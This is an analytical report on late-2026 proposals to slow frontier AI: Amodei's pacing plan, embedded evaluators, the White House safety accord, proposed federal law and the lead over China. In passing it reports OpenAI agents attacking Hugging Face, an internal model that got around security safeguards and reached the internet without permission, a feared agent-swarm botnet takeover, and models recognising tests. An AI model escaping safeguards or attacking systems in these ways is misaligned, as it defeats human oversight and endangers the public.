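On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that good safety work makes a model easier to sell, and that a lab can point to its well-known safety researchers as a reason to trust it, so someone who stays may speed up the race they are worried about. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing. Some of them argued that the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

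Employees also have good reasons to stay. They built the monitoring and weapons classifiers that the labs now rely on, and outsiders often see only redacted evidence about whether these work. People who leave also lose their say in future decisions. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) considers the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. People can also stay while believing the danger is serious. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models to be low-risk.

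Whether a worried employee should stay depends largely on their job. Someone whose monitoring project would end without them has a good reason to stay, at least if they are prepared to resign publicly when managers overrule them. An employee who makes models more capable has much less reason to stay, because the lab's safety doesn't depend on that work. Resignations also have less effect as they become more common. Coxon's was news partly because few people had left Anthropic with such a public warning, and the twentieth such departure would probably get little coverage.

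### Amodei's three steps

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide, with missile treaties as a loose model. Its chief executive set out a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

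Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed it. Models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Today's models offer plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks labs can keep training, but should take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so.

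| Step | What it involves | Who has to act | Position in early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents | Each company can do it alone; **Anthropic has committed to it** | Evaluators at work in Anthropic; a pilot at OpenAI |
| 2. Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The other labs, and governments that must make some of it legal | A voluntary accord without limits on pace |
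| 3. Global coordination | Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify them | The US, China and others | A planned US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

Only the first step binds Anthropic, and that commitment is voluntary. The company had withdrawn another voluntary promise seven months earlier. The first step doesn't slow anything down by itself. It gives outsiders a way to check whether a lab is keeping any later promise to slow down, which Amodei says is its purpose. Most of the slowing would come from the second and third steps, which Anthropic can only ask for.

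*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals responded within hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. Agreeing with an essay on social media commits a company to very little, and Hassabis was right about the details, since nobody had yet said how much companies would slow down.

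Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented from the agreement, and Washington then called the idea a hoax (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Less than three weeks later, Nvidia and the White House both signed an AI safety accord.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and question the staff who make them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic by mid-October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

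Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors work for the state, and a bank can't choose them or edit their findings, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and can require them to remove sensitive information. METR did negotiate the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's own conclusions depend on the missing material, so readers can at least know when a finding rests on evidence they can't see.

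Another weakness is that Anthropic is paying Accenture, even though it says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and it can do more of that if its clients trust the models.

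Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, slightly more than its average revenue per day in the third quarter. The money could pay for many evaluators, but they would have to invent much of the job, because no standards yet exist for what they should be able to see or how they should report what they find. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that access is useful only if the evaluators also have expertise and tests that others can repeat.

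### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of the big technology companies met President Trump at the White House. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the resulting accord on "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign it.

The accord has four layers: technical controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary but leaves room for later legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

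The September text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. The first two columns below are based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the last column is a judgement about the wording.

| Layer | Promise and deadline | What the wording leaves open |
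| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Each company can set its own minimum |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Independent audit | Hire an external auditor by 31 December | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must end |
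| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January | This is only an aim, and one meeting would meet it |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which had no schedule. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But a company could keep every promise in the table without changing any decision about a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already had monitoring teams and outside evaluators, so they can meet the first deadlines with few changes.

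Companies face no penalty for missing a date. The administration could still punish a company informally, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but that power depends on what the president wants, and Trump opposes a slowdown. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The executives had asked for help with pacing, but they received a programme of audits. Audits are useful and could support a limit later, but they don't solve the problem the petition described.

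### Who would write the rules

The accord leaves each company to write its own standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman offered a starting point for shared standards. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and a requirement that a lab show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold.

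The second idea is close to what labs already promise in their safety frameworks, though a shared threshold would stop each lab from choosing its own. The first is new, and OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's next-word prediction is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show whether a model will break into a website. An "evolving" limit could also rise whenever a model got close to it. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) read the proposal that way in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment that shares the essay's title, and called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

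Amodei would give the job to the government. He suggested that new legislation could empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. His second essay on pacing, also published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five parts:

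- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, would have to pass before a much more capable model could help to improve future models.
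- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last part, Amodei considers two methods. The government could limit the computing power that labs spend on AI research, or it could block models that reach a threshold without matching safeguards. He prefers blocking models, because it rewards labs for building safer technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, prefers limiting computing power. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, and expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is so weak.

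Lifland has the better argument on enforcement. An inspector can count chips and check how they are used, but deciding whether safeguards are sufficient requires tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. OpenAI's rule about Critical models showed how much time a company can gain while it decides whether a threshold applies. But Amodei's method gives labs a better reason to do safety work, since a limit on computing power would bind careful and careless labs equally.

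Congress had passed none of this by the time he wrote. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled and that Republicans have mostly followed Trump in resisting regulation. Several proposals are pending. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The Frontier Act is more moderate, and a leaked Anthropic draft was a variation on it, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Amodei also supports three bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

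State law is the most awkward subject for Anthropic. In October, Mowshowitz thought the company's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. If Anthropic now lobbies for a bill like the one Amodei described, critics of its draft will have won an important concession.

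Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their Senate leader's office has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a bill that slows the labs would need many Republican votes.

### What the companies have done since September

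Amodei also listed steps Anthropic was taking without a law requiring them. Besides admitting evaluators, it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next generation of models, from November until January at the earliest. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

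The company had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including senior leaders, were following. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number could reflect thorough work or how exposed the company had been, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

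The last measure is a short version of the waiting period Amodei wants in law. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams may use the model from the first day.

Suppose a lab waits w days before using a new model that makes research s times as fast. During the wait, the lab does w days' worth of work at the old speed, which would have taken w/s days with the new model. The wait therefore delays all later work by w − w/s days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays later work by 7 days, and a 75-day wait delays it by 37.5. The delay repeats with each new model and grows as models become better at research, so the rule slows a lab most when self-improvement is fastest.

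Lifland's group has modelled these measures in more detail. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues in the meantime. These figures are all medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last one is a slight underestimate.

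Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Its commercial cost may be substantial, but Lifland estimates that the less conspicuous 14-day rule would slow AI down far more. The postponement can still be worthwhile if six weeks is enough for real progress on security and alignment.

However, the 14-day rule is an experiment that Anthropic can end. Constantin writes that the company had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, a stronger claim than the "may imminently meet" in its share filing. If so, Anthropic has passed that threshold and is observing a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants Congress to impose.

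Outsiders may be able to judge some of this from published figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company said it would expect these numbers to change if labs coordinated on pacing. A promise to slow down would be much easier to check if every lab regularly published the same three measures.

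OpenAI has also delayed training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company held back training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI had already paused training in the summer and cancelled GPT-6.1. Anthropic's latest delay, by contrast, did not follow an incident.

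The other companies have less to show for their pledges. Google, Meta and SpaceX signed the accord, and their first deadlines fall on 31 December. On 29 November, eleven weeks after Hassabis endorsed pacing, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. The company may have supervised that work carefully, but it was promoting the process that Amodei had given as his first reason for slowing down.

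### How long a lead over China would last

Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down indefinitely. He wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead" that US companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them.

Suppose US labs halve their pace while Chinese labs continue as before. Each month, US labs make half a month's progress at the old speed and Chinese labs make a full month's, so the US lead shrinks by half a month. A three-month lead would last six months. If US labs cut their pace by only a quarter, it would last a year. In both cases, by the time the lead is gone, US labs would be three months behind where they would otherwise have been. Slowing more gently spreads the same delay over a longer period, so the total delay can't exceed the lead.

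Estimates of the lead vary. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best model with downloadable ("open") weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei thinks US labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh.

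| Estimate of the lead | How long it lasts at half pace | How long it lasts at three-quarters pace | Total delay gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka: 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity only: 6–7 months | 12–14 months | 24–28 months | 6–7 months |
| Amodei: 6–12 months | 12–24 months | 24–48 months | 6–12 months |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but only the top of his own range allows even one year. On these figures, the second step of his plan can't achieve its purpose without the third. Even his proposed waiting period would be hard to fit within the lead. Lifland estimates that it could delay the automation of most office work by up to five months, which is longer than Raschka's figure for the lead but shorter than Epoch AI's.

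The same arithmetic applies between US labs, where the leads are shorter. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up less than a month ahead of its rivals. If Anthropic slowed to half pace, that lead would last less than two months, so the company has good reason to want a law that binds everyone.

Gaps between open and closed models are an imperfect measure of a national lead, though. They compare only public models, and the leading US labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, and may have others that nobody outside has seen. A country's open-weight models don't reliably show how advanced its labs are either. Raschka found the best American open-weight model six months behind the frontier, which doesn't mean that American labs are six months behind. And a developer can match an older model on benchmarks without having enough chips to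 train the next one or to run thousands of copies of it on research. The true lead could be longer or shorter than three months, and governments would need better evidence than a benchmark chart before basing policy on it.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace whatever US labs did. Some of their progress probably comes from copying, for example through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If half of their progress depended on the US frontier and US labs halved their pace, Chinese labs would slow to three quarters of theirs. The lead would then shrink by only a quarter of a month each month, so a three-month lead would last a year, and the total delay would double to six months. Stricter export controls and better security for model weights would also help by slowing Chinese labs, and Amodei wants both alongside his domestic rules.

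Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than any lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing. The pause is the weak point of this plan because it would use up the lead during negotiations, and Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having similar doubts. But a pause of a few weeks would use only a small part of even a three-month lead, and it would test whether China was willing to respond.

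### Regulatory capture and self-appointed authority

On the day of the first essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors.

By his own test, the charge looks weaker than it did in September, since both companies have since held back training or releases to their own disadvantage. Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up wouldn't face the burden until it had nearly caught up. Still, a rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the companies in their present order, which benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading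 the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The waiting period is an exception, because the lab whose newest model speeds up research the most, which may well be Anthropic, would lose the most from it.

People doubted Anthropic's sincerity before the essay appeared. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think the company's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Parts of the AI safety movement agree with him. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke at the protest.

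Karpf is less concerned with whether Amodei is sincere than with his authority, since nobody chose him to decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop. The companies say much the same. OpenAI wrote in June that such decisions "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could put the public at risk.

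Karpf's objection is a good reason to pass a law, but it only weakly supports a lab keeping its present speed until one passes, since nobody elected the company to make that choice either. A lab that slows down should still take the objection into account, for example by saying in advance what evidence would end the delay and letting its evaluators publish whether that evidence exists. Anthropic has said only that it will extend its present delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.
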